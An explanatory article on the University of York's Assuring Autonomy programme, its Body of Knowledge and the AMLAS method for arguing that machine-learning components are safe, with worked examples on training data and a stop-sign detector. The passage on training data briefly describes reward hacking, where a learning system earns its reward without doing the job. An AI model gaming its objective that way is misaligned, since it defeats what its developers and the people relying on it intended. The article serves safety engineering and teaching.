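# The Assuring Autonomy International Programme and its Body of Knowledge on safety assurance

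## What was the programme, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research and training programme at the University of York, in England, on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and drones that inspect mines by themselves, make decisions free from human control. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 under John McDermid, a York professor who specialises in software safety. The university shared the cost with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that owns the ship-inspection and engineering company Lloyd's Register. McDermid's team wanted to work out how developers can show regulators or customers that an autonomous system is safe enough to use. They published the Body of Knowledge, an online collection of guidance, and AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning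 component is safe. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), also at York, took over the work in 2024.

### The gap in assurance

The programme grew out of a study by its main funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation. In March 2016 the Foundation brought engineers, business people, a lawyer, a sociologist and government officials to London for two days to discuss how robots might improve safety. David Lane of Heriot-Watt University and four co-authors wrote up the results in the Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). They were hopeful about robots. In the 1970s divers maintained North Sea oil platforms at great risk; by the 1990s remotely operated vehicles had largely replaced them, and deaths and injuries fell. But a robot that inspects a pressure vessel becomes part of what keeps the vessel safe, so somebody has to vouch for the robot too. Otherwise, Lane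 and his co-authors warned, the robot limits how far anyone can trust the whole installation.

When the University of York (2017) announced the programme that November, it said the review had found that assuring and regulating autonomous systems was one of the biggest obstacles to gaining their benefits. That ranking was York's, as Lane and his co-authors listed assurance beside data sharing, cybersecurity, public trust and skills. They added, however, that most of their recommendations were ultimately about assurance, where they saw "white space" for the Foundation to fill.

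The technical difficulty arises because safety engineers normally start from a written specification. They write down what the software must do, check that this description is right, and then test or prove that the code complies with it. The programme's glossary, the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, likewise defines validation as evaluating whether a specification is correct and verification as evaluating whether a system complies with one.

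Machine learning breaks this chain near the beginning. The developer of a pedestrian detector collects labelled images instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. She can still write a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but no part of the model corresponds to it, and a reviewer cannot tell from the parameters which pedestrians the model will miss. The training images largely take the place of a detailed specification. If they include few wheelchair users or no snow, the model may perform badly on both, and inspecting the code will not reveal the problem.

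Lane and his co-authors raised a narrower form of the problem, about components that keep learning after they enter service. Certification relies on tests done at a given moment, and a system that keeps learning may later learn something that undermines the results. Developers could switch the learning off before testing and leave it off, but the review objected that this gives up part of what makes learning systems attractive. It also leaves open how to verify a robot for situations nobody has foreseen.

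Tim Kelly, a York professor and member of the programme's team, raised more open questions in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, a set of slides from September 2018. He asked how engineers could see enough of what a system had learnt to vouch for its safety, and whether they could finish their reasoning before the system went into operation or would have to continue it while the system ran. He also asked how to assure normal functions, when safety engineers had traditionally concentrated on failure. The classic analysis starts from a broken part, such as a burst brake hose, and traces the consequences, but a pedestrian detector can miss a cyclist even when every part of the car works as built. Kelly wrote that many of the problems had no known solution, and that the programme had neither the money nor the expertise to solve them alone.

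### Hazards, safety cases and arguments

York's glossary defines a hazard as a state of a system from which ordinary events and actions can lead to an accident. A robot rolling towards a person it has not detected is in a hazardous state, and a collision would be the accident. Risk is the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability, and safety is the degree to which a system is free from that risk. A developer therefore has to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

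Assurance means "justified confidence in a property", here safety. A machine may be safe but lack assurance because nobody has good grounds to think it is safe. The usual way to set out those grounds is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. York's documents use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers properties other than safety. British regulators required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore platforms long before anyone tried to write one for machine learning.

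To see how such an argument fits together, suppose a robot cart carries linen along hospital corridors at one metre per second.

- **Claim:** the cart is acceptably safe in these corridors at this speed.
- **Strategy:** take each known hazard in turn and argue that the cart controls it.
- **Claim about one hazard:** the cart stops before it reaches a person standing in its path. This rests on two smaller claims, that the detector reports the person from at least two metres away and that the cart halts within one metre of the report.
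- **Evidence:** measured stopping distances with a full load for the brakes, and test results on recordings from the corridors for the detector.

The braking claim is easy to check. If the cart takes half a second to react, it travels half a metre in that time. If it then slows by one metre per second every second, it needs another half metre to stop, which makes one metre in total. You can test this in a few afternoons with a tape measure. The claim assumes that the floor is dry, and the safety case should include that assumption.

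The detector is harder to assure. It may be unclear how many recordings are enough, or whether they include a patient who has fallen to the floor. York's glossary term for this kind of doubt is "assurance deficit", meaning a specific source of uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge or information. AMLAS covers this part of the argument, which concerns the learned component.

Safety engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it. Rounded boxes at the side hold the context, such as the hospital's floor plan and the list of hazards, and ovals hold the assumptions. The diagram lets a reviewer trace each claim to the test beneath it and notice any claim that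 has no test, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Much of the cart's argument would also apply to a robot that delivers meals. An engineer can replace the cart, the hospital and the speed with blanks to make an argument pattern, an outline that other teams can fill in for their own systems. The meal robot team still has to measure the robot's brakes, test its detector and check whether the pattern leaves out a hazard that linen does not pose, such as hot soup spilling.

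### Autonomous and automatic

York's glossary defines "automatic" as able to operate independently of human control and "autonomy" as the capability to make decisions free from human control. The difference lies in "decisions", by which York meant those that a person might otherwise have taken and that require some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or telling a person from a lamp-post. Choosing which branch of a program to execute, which all software does, is not a decision in this sense. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic but not autonomous, because its surroundings are simple and it has only one thing to do.

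York expected the term "autonomous" to fit where the environment is open, as on a public road, where the range of possible choices is very large, and where the system is considerably uncertain about what is happening or what to do. The Foundation's 2016 review had made much the same distinction. It classed dishwashers, car washes and anti-lock brakes as automatic because their makers place each sensor to measure exactly the quantity that triggers the next step.

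York admitted that the boundary is not sharp. It asked readers to interpret the definition flexibly and to include systems that share decisions with a human. It deliberately left "influence" out of the definition because a self-driving car should respond to the cars and pedestrians around it. For assurance, a system's features matter more than whether it meets the definition. A kettle's designer can list and test every situation the kettle will meet, but nobody can do that for a self-driving car in city traffic.

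### What the programme did

Kelly's slides divided the work into four strands, which all either fed the Body of Knowledge or drew on it. The most visible consisted of demonstrator projects, in which the programme paid a team to study assurance on a real or prototype system. York meant other organisations to carry out significant parts of the programme, and the first five projects show the spread:

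- assistive robots in healthcare, led by Bristol Robotics
- construction machines that work together, with Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden
- robots that share factory work with people, in Italy
- the management of medication in an intensive care unit in Derby
- autonomous road vehicles, led by the safety consultancy Adelard and using vehicles in Japan

The programme funded more projects through open calls. At the official launch in July 2018, McDermid offered between £100,000 and £500,000 each to up to ten projects, according to the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018). A year later the programme awarded just over £1.2m to five teams, as York reported in *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019).

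In the end there were 26 demonstrator projects, with more than £5.5m invested in them, or a little over £200,000 each, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) count 22 in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, although all three work at York. Their breakdown is still the best guide to how the projects were spread across sectors. Seven of the 22 concerned health and social care, four cars and three ships. Manufacturing and aviation had two each, and mining, space, agriculture and quarrying had one each.

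The programme's staff at York also did more basic research, for example on how to assure deep learning and on "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers would update while a system is running. Training began with awareness sessions for senior staff and a study of what a master's course should contain. By February 2023 the University of York was advertising a master's module on the safety of autonomy and machine learning. The last strand was support for an international community. York invited visiting fellows from industry, universities and regulators, held conferences on healthcare AI with NHS Digital, and joined research institutes in Germany, France and Belgium in a European network for young researchers.

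The University of York's retrospective account, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, reports 26 demonstrator projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers, over 1,000 people trained, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. These figures show how active the programme was and that its work reached people outside York, but not whether it made robots safer. Measuring any safety gain would require a comparison of, for example, near misses or design faults between teams that used the guidance and similar teams that did not.

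### The change to the Centre, and the money

York's contract with the Foundation covered five years from January 2018, but the programme lasted six. The trustees reported an award of follow-on funding in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023). In *The Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the University of York dates the launch of the Centre, the programme's successor, to January 2024. The university announced the launch on its news page on 3 April. McDermid stayed on as director. The purpose shifted somewhat. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), the trustees wrote that the first grant had funded new knowledge and frameworks for assurance, while the second was for applying those frameworks to real uses of the technology and for skills and education.

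The programme's £12m budget is made up of £10m from the Foundation and about £2m from York. York's share is for management and leadership, according to Kelly's slides.

The £13.9m comes entirely from the Foundation and covers both the programme and the Centre. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists it as a single grant for 2017 to 2028. 360Giving's *University of York*, which draws on an open grants database, lists two grants, of £10,000,000 and £3,991,201, with award dates from October 2017 to January 2024. The larger grant matches the Foundation's original pledge to the programme, which leaves just under £4m for the Centre. The £12m also includes that first £10m, so adding the £12m and the £13.9m together would count it twice.

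The third sum comes from the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* home page, which describes the Centre as a £10m partnership with the Foundation. The second grant accounts for about two fifths of that, and neither partner itemises the other £6m or so. The Foundation's trustees say York has attracted public funding for a doctoral training centre and a gift from the Jacobs Foundation for the new Centre, but they do not say whether the £10m includes this money.

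The Institute for Safe Autonomy, also at York, is a laboratory building, distinct from the programme, that the University of York values at £45m. The Foundation's 2023 report mentions £41.6m of spending on the Institute in a paragraph about the programme. That is more than three times the programme's whole budget, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

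## What does the Body of Knowledge contain, and what became of it?

McDermid set out his plan for the Body of Knowledge in June 2018, about six months into the programme. He wanted a "trustworthy wiki" that developers, regulators, insurers and others could query. It would have curators, because a regulator can hardly base an approval on a page that anyone can edit.

He built the plan around "critical barriers to assurance and regulation", the problems most likely to stop a developer from making a convincing safety case or a regulator from accepting one. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018) lists adaptation, explanations, handover, monitoring, risk acceptance and the investigation of accidents among them. Handover is when a machine passes control to a person, who may no longer be paying attention.

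One of McDermid's examples was a care robot that lifts people. Such a robot might have no obvious way to fail safely. A factory robot can usually cut its power when something goes wrong, but a care robot that stops halfway through a lift leaves the patient hanging in the air. A principle for this problem would be that the robot must always be able to reach a position in which the person is safe. The practice is what a particular team does to follow the principle, such as fitting arms that sink slowly to the bed when the power fails and testing them with a weighted dummy. The principle would also apply to a drone or a ferry, but the sinking arms would not. York could write down principles for everybody, but it needed people who had built the machines to supply the practices.

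### How the collection is arranged

In April 2019 Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, gave the collection its lasting structure. He arranged it by assurance objectives, the things a developer must demonstrate when putting an autonomous system into operation, and grouped them into four areas:

1. Defining the required behaviour. The developer identifies hazards, describes the operating environment and works out what the system must do to stay safe.
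2. Implementing that behaviour. This is the largest area, and it includes machine learning, simulation, explainability and monitoring.
3. Understanding and controlling deviations from the required behaviour, for example when a sensor gives wrong readings.
4. Gaining approval to operate, from a regulator or whoever else has the power to refuse.

Most of the barriers from 2018 reappear as headings in this structure. Explanations and monitoring are in the second area, and risk acceptance and accident investigation are in the fourth.

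For the second area, Hawkins used a model that divides an autonomous system into four functions: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the hospital example, the linen cart's camera captures an image of the corridor (sensing), a detector identifies a person ahead (understanding), the control software triggers a stop (deciding) and the brakes engage (acting). Each function has its own requirements and checks.

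Suppose the cart hits a patient. The camera may have been pointing at a bright window, or the detector may have mistaken her for a laundry bag because she was crouching. The software may have tried to steer around her where there was no room, or the brakes may have worn out. An engineer who knows only that the cart failed to stop cannot tell which of these to fix. The model is less helpful for a neural network that turns camera images straight into steering commands, because the designer has no separate "understanding" step to write requirements for or test.

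Hawkins gave each entry an objective, the context that explains it, and approaches to demonstrating that a system meets it. He also supplied a template assurance case, an argument pattern whose claims refer to the entries. A developer filling in the template for her own robot can, for example, consult the entry on training data to see what would support a claim about that data. The template's usefulness therefore depends on the entries, and in 2019 many of the approaches were still listed as "TBD".

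### An entry on training data

One of the entries York completed is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*. Its objective is that the developer trains the algorithm to satisfy its safety requirements, using data "sufficiently representative" of the environment and scenarios in which the system will operate.

The context adds the conditions that the data must cover all the operating scenarios and the model must not over-fit. A model over-fits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that hold for new ones. The developer can check for this by comparing the model's results on training data and unseen data. If the cart's detector finds 99% of the people in the training recordings but only 80% in recordings it has never processed, it has probably over-fitted.

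York also outlined what the guidance should discuss, including the different questions raised by training a system in the real world, in a simulator or in both. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, York warned of "reward hacking", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the job. For example, a cart that earns points for avoiding collisions might learn never to leave its bay.

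The full guidance came from Rob Ashmore of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and two members of the York programme. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, start from the requirements that the model has to satisfy. They divide the work on data into four activities:

- collection, from the real world or a synthetic environment, or by reusing an existing data set
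- preprocessing, which adjusts each sample, for example by resizing an image or attaching a label
- augmentation, which makes several new samples out of an existing one, often because real ones are expensive or unethical to collect
- analysis, which guides the collection and augmentation and checks the result

The finished data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A set containing only German road signs is not relevant to a car on British roads. Complete data include suitable combinations of features across the whole range of inputs. An animal data set is incomplete if the background reveals the species, since the model can then learn to recognise the background. For a classifier, balance mainly means having suitable numbers of samples in each class. Accuracy requires sound sensors, correct labels and software that does not corrupt the files.

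Ashmore and colleagues distinguish completeness from balance. An engineer can check balance from the data set alone, but checking completeness also requires knowing where the system will work. The linen cart's recordings might show as many patients as staff and still be incomplete, because the team filmed patients only during the day and the cart also runs at night.

Following these steps gives the developer two separate data sets. The first is for training the model and tuning it during development. The second is for verification, and an independent team can use it to check the model afterwards. This second set must go through the same four activities and meet the same four standards.

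This guidance is specific enough to change what a team does. It gives no general figure for how much data is enough, and probably could not, because the answer depends on the hazard and on what else protects the patient. For detailed methods, the three authors refer readers to their longer survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). Their reading list includes an algorithm for finding large empty regions in a data set, which is directly relevant to completeness. They do not cover reward hacking, so a team that uses reinforcement learning will need other guidance on it.

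A second piece of guidance under the same heading covers off-road vehicles. In *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training*, Gadd and Martini of the University of Oxford write that research on autonomous vehicles has concentrated on structured, human-built surroundings. Farming, mining, forestry and construction also need vehicles that can cope with treacherous ground and with rare but critical scenes. Gadd and Martini recommend considering which sensors complement one another in such places. York often paired guidance for any industry with guidance for a single sector, as it did here. AMLAS later gave much fuller guidance on the machine-learning entries.

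### How much of it York filled in

York put the first practical guidance online on 8 April 2020. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020) calls the collection the "central pillar" of the programme and reports 67 areas for consideration, each with a definition and a description. York staff, visiting fellows and the demonstrator project teams wrote the guidance. York invited anyone else who wanted to contribute to send an email.

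The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge* later included an index that linked directly to the guidance. The index lists 28 of the 67 headings, distributed as follows.

| Area | Headings defined | Headings in the guidance index |
|---|---|---|
| Defining required behaviour | 10 | 7 |
| Implementation | 35 | 15 |
| Deviations | 13 | 4 |
| Gaining approval | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 28 |

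One of the 28, on validating safety requirements, has no guidance listed under it, so the safe count is 27, or about 40%.

The heading on interactions between humans and machines has the most guidance, with eight pieces. These come from social care, manufacturing, aviation, healthcare and the car industry, and several are named after demonstrator projects. Explainability has five pieces. All the headings on machine learning in the second area have guidance, and so does simulation. York evidently got the most material where its own researchers were active or where many projects had met the same difficulty. This is a sensible way to collect practical experience, but projects were unlikely to write about a topic just to fill a gap in the structure.

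Some of the gaps probably do little harm. The guidance in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.1.4 Defining acting requirements* is still "To be determined", but engineers were writing requirements for brakes and motors long before anyone connected them to a neural network. Guidance is also missing from the Centre's *3.1.5 Identifying infrastructure deviations*, which matters more for a vehicle that relies on roadside signals than for one that uses only its onboard equipment.

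The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations* has a more serious gap, since it offers no guidance on finding these deviations. York explains there that even a team that has done its best to satisfy every safety requirement must still look for mechanisms that could make the learned component go wrong in operation, such as those behind false alarms and missed objects. York adds that such deviations are often harder to find than in traditional systems. Sensing deviations are the only specific kind with an entry in the index.

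The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's Body of Knowledge has the least guidance on approval. Of the four parts of *4. Gaining approval for operation of RAS*, only the one on conforming to rules and regulations has any guidance. The parts on risk acceptance, providing enough confidence in the required behaviour, and investigating incidents and accidents have none. This is a large omission for a programme that set out to help developers convince regulators. It is perhaps understandable, because York's engineers could study how to test a detector but had no authority to decide how much risk a hospital should accept.

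McDermid's care robot shows how hard that decision can be. Nurses injure their backs lifting patients, and a robot could spare them, but it might drop a patient. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme recognised that a robot may remove a worker from danger or do a difficult task more reliably, and that whoever approves it will often have to weigh risks against benefits and allow for uncertainty in both. The care robot would also shift harm from nurses to patients, and a simple total of injuries would not show this. York's guidance on how to weigh the risks and benefits is again "To be determined".

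The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits* is missing from the index but is still of some use. In it, York says that developers who lack knowledge the safety case needs can change the design or the requirements, restrict how the system operates, gather more information, or accept the risk. York also suggests lifting restrictions gradually as experience accumulates. For example, the hospital could run its cart at half speed in a single corridor, then open up the others after some months without trouble. York promised further guidance on this "incremental assurance", but the entry still contains only an outline.

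By 2021 the collection had 35 pieces of guidance and had received 5,600 unique page views. There were more pieces than headings with guidance because one heading can hold several. Web analytics normally count a unique view once per page and visit, so a reader who opens ten entries in one visit adds ten to the total. The number of readers was therefore probably well below 5,600, and the figure does not show whether they were developers, regulators or students. York did put a form on the index page asking visitors for details that would show which jobs and organisations used the guidance.

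The collection remains online, but the University of York now presents it as part of an archive of the programme's work. The menu on the Centre's website lists it under the old programme, apart from the Centre's own "Guidance" section. York has kept revising its separate method documents, including *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, which it revised in July 2026. The wiki that McDermid planned would have needed the same continued revision across 67 headings and several industries.

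### Links with the safety workshops

McDermid's 2018 plan included workshops with stakeholders and liaison with other groups writing guidance. Much of the contact with other researchers took place at existing meetings and often depended on individuals from York, especially McDermid.

He gave a talk in 2019 at AISafety, a workshop held alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He also helped to organise AISafety and its sister workshop SafeAI, which is held alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These workshops brought together safety engineers and AI researchers, who had mostly published in different places and may not have been familiar with each other's problems, such as reward hacking or satisfying a rail regulator.

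The AI Safety Landscape initiative grew out of the same circle. Its members wanted to map the needs, problems and methods of AI safety, which overlapped with what York was attempting for autonomous systems. They listed the Body of Knowledge as related work, which shows that they considered it relevant, though a listing is weaker evidence than a safety case that relies on the guidance.

York academics also helped to organise WAISE, the workshop on AI safety engineering at SAFECOMP, a long-running European conference on the safety of computer systems. The audience there already knew what a safety case was, but in January 2020 McDermid presented the subject to a different audience, at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. *Assuring Autonomy* (McDermid, 2020) covered complex and open environments, the interaction between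 people and autonomous vehicles, regulation, and "safety of the intended functionality", the car industry's term for avoiding hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

The programme's links with the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, go back almost to its start. At the club's symposium in York in February 2018, McDermid and Daffey (2018) surveyed the difficulty of assessing AI in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence and its role in Autonomy*, using ships as their example. They argued that many of the issues do not depend on the application. Guidance that applies to any industry makes sense only if that is true, and York later labelled much of its guidance "cross-domain". York researchers presented their review of the demonstrator projects at the 2025 symposium.

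The club also has a Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), which McDermid's plan had listed for liaison. SASWG writes its own guidance for much the same readers, and the fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), appeared just after the programme ended. Like the Body of Knowledge, it starts from objectives and is meant for any industry. Unlike Hawkins, who offered a template, SASWG doesn't tie its guidance to a particular structure of safety argument. A company that already has its own way of writing safety cases may therefore find SASWG's document easier to adopt, but a small robotics firm writing its first would probably get more help from York's template, at least for the claims whose entries York had filled in.

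## How does AMLAS build a safety case for machine learning?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building a safety case for one machine-learning component, such as an object detector. It uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to diagram the safety case.

Colin Paterson, a York researcher, presented the AMLAS process at a workshop in New York in February 2020, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). The first full version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), followed a year later and set out 17 activities. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 because it reorganised the work on deployment.

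The running example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car on British roads. Nobody built the car, and the figures are examples of what a team might write down, not measurements.

### How the stages fit together

Each stage ends with an argument pattern for the team to fill in, and the six completed patterns make up the safety case. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. Two branches support this claim, one about development and one about deployment. In the development branch, the team argues that it has translated the safety requirements properly into machine-learning terms and that the model meets the translated requirements. Arguments about data and training supplement this branch. They give a reviewer grounds to trust how the team made the model, though they can't show that the model is safe.

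The activities run alongside development because much of the evidence is a record of decisions, such as why the developers chose one kind of model or threw out certain images. A team that records these decisions a year later has to reconstruct its reasons. In May 2022, York released a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio that assembles the safety case as teams work. The tool is available from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

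Teams may also have to return to earlier stages. Programmers can usually fix a conventional program that fails a test by correcting the faulty lines, but a neural network has no such lines, so the team has to change something earlier, such as the data, the training or the requirements. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, so the developers collect more sunny images. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer tool whose use in clinics revealed hazards that its designers had missed, so the team returned further back, to its original hazard analysis.

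### Stage 1: scoping

The team starts with the safety requirements of the whole system and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component. It uses these to work out what the component must do to keep the system safe. The component's requirements don't yet mention machine learning, so a conventional program in the same role would have to meet them too. These requirements define the top claim of the safety case, and the descriptions provide its context. AMLAS assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right system requirements, so a mistake there can pass through the later stages unnoticed.

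For stop signs, engineers might begin with how many signs a careful and competent human driver misses per 1,000 miles, and how many signs the car will meet over that distance. They also need to know how many camera frames the car gets of each sign. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the right location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
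- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They give no calculation for these figures, but anyone can check them roughly by assuming a speed and a frame rate. If the car brakes at three metres per second squared after a one-second delay, it needs about 71 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 105 metres from 50 mph, so 80 metres is enough only on slower roads.

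At 40 mph and 10 frames a second, the camera takes about 45 frames over the 80 metres, and the detector can miss the sign in two of them and still meet the 95% requirement. This should do little harm if the team scores each sign separately. If it pools the frames from 20 signs, however, a detector could miss one sign completely, detect the other 19 in every frame and still score 95%. The car might then drive past one stop sign in twenty.

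At 10 frames a second, a 1% limit on false detections allows one every 10 seconds on average, or 360 an hour. A car that braked for each of them would risk rear-end collisions, so its safety also depends on how it combines frames. If it braked only after three detections in a row, and the errors were independent, it would brake unnecessarily about once in 28 hours of driving. But a red advertisement that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so unnecessary braking could be much more frequent.

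### Stage 2: requirements

The team now turns the safety requirements into ones that a machine-learning developer can train and test against. Under AMLAS, these must cover both performance and robustness, which is the model's ability to work when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Experts then review the new requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. The results support the claim that the new requirements are a valid translation of the old ones.

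Paterson and colleagues translate the three stop-sign requirements into one performance requirement of at least 0.90 mean average precision. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence score. The developer picks a cut-off and ignores boxes that score below it. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision.

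Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, from zero to one. A perfect detector scores 1. *EPSM* (2025), a paper on measuring perception in self-driving cars, defines average precision for one type of object and mean average precision as the average over all types. If stop signs are the only type that matters, the two scores are the same.

A predicted box must also be in roughly the right place to count as correct. Testers measure this by intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common minimum is 0.5.

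The robustness requirement is that the detector keeps its 0.90 under the conditions the car is likely to meet. Paterson and colleagues list six features that vary. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden have three each.

### Stage 3: data

Because the data largely replace a detailed specification, the team writes requirements for them too. In AMLAS, these requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, the four properties that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson identified in their 2019 survey. The team then gathers three separate datasets. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidates on internal test data, while a separate team keeps the verification data for the final check.

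The evidence from this stage includes a report that justifies the data requirements, a log of how the team collected and altered the images, and the results of checking the images against the requirements. This evidence supports the claim that the data are good enough for developing and verifying the model. In the stop-sign example, the available images have several shortcomings, each of which the team has to deal with.

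| Property | Requirement | Difficulty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera | They come from a different camera | Argue that it performs comparably and has the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs occur on British roads | The images come from Germany | Remove signs that do not apply in Britain |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | People draw the boxes and make mistakes | Train them and check a random sample |
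| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Too few wildlife warnings and too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife warnings and leave out some speed limits |
| Completeness | Images cover every viable combination of the six features | Too few images with heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

Removing the irrelevant signs may not make the German images suitable. Germans drive on the right, so their stop signs usually stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones. The team would have to show that the detector does not rely on which side of the road a sign is on.

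Completeness is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Paterson and colleagues do not give a total, but their six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. At 100 images per combination, the team would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone, or fewer if it leaves out combinations that cannot occur.

Hawkins and colleagues work through a similar case with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems. The team should look for gaps systematically and explain why those gaps do not undermine the safety case. One gap might be having no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. If the team uses synthetic rain to fill a gap, it must show that the simulation is close enough to real rain.

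### Stage 4: learning

The developers choose a type of model, train several candidates and test them on the internal test data. They record their choices and the reasons for them in a development log. The log and the test results support the claim that they developed the model adequately for its safety requirements.

To detect the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, partly because other teams have used it for self-driving cars. They suggest starting from a network that an autonomous truck has already used, which saves computing time. The developers then have to explain in the log why a truck's view of the road is similar enough to a car's.

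Training involves chance, so the candidate models differ slightly and several may pass. Suppose model A misses the sign in 2% of frames and gives false alarms in 0.8%, model B misses it in 4% and gives false alarms in 0.3%, and model C has rates of 4% and 0.9%. All three meet the limits on missed and false detections. The team can discard C, because A makes fewer errors of both kinds. A and B are "Pareto optimal", meaning no other candidate has a lower rate of one error without a higher rate of the other. To choose between them, the team must decide which error is more dangerous for this car.

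### Stage 5: verification

People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data, which the developers have never seen. If the developers knew which images caused trouble, they could produce a model that handled those images but still failed on similar ones. The verification team looks for realistic ways to break the model, so its data need not be balanced or complete. It might include many images of partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The test results and a record of how the team kept its data separate support the claim that the model meets each machine-learning safety requirement.

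Fog is a particular concern for the car's sensors. Paterson and colleagues propose adding increasing amounts of artificial fog to the verification images until the detector's mean average precision drops below 0.90. In their made-up graph, this happens at a fog level of 0.5. If the car will only encounter thinner fog than this in normal use, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough.

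The number 0.5 means little until someone relates it to visibility on a real road. Paterson and colleagues also want the detector to do at least as well in fog as a highly competent human driver, but the graph cannot show whether it does without results from drivers in the same fog.

Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert for the fog test. This York tool combines testing with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model has some property. For a given image, it can prove that fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer. *DeepCert* (2021) demonstrated the tool on image classifiers, including one for German traffic signs. A classifier only names what is in a picture, so Paterson and colleagues propose another method for checking the position of the boxes. They also warn that formal verification still takes too much computation for many of the large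 networks that industry uses.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. In their example, independent tests caught failures that the developers' tests had missed. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle, which had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' tests, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and averaged about 16 steps in those zones. The verification team then ran 250 further trials, starting the vehicle close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to more than 23 steps, so Imrie and colleagues recommended going back to stage 3.

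Even the earlier pass was weaker than it looks, because some missions could still have taken well over 20 steps when the average was 16. Going back also creates a problem, because developers learn something about the verification tests from each failed round. A careful team would prepare some new tests before trying again.

### Stage 6: deployment

A model that passes its tests on the developers' computers may do worse in the car. The team therefore records its assumptions about the hardware, software, sensors and surroundings, compares them with the real platform, and tests the component after installing it. In the deployment branch of the safety case, the results support the claim that the component still meets its original safety requirements as part of the system.

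In the example, the car has the expected computer, but that computer needs a lighter version of the software library the developers used. Converting the model for this version compresses it by storing its weights less precisely, which can make it less accurate. The team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware to check that the compressed model still satisfies the limits on missed signs, false detections and position.

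The claim also has to remain true in service. Onboard monitors can check whether the detector still meets its requirements and switch the car to another component or mode if it doesn't. Engineers also need to watch for wider changes that make the requirements out of date.

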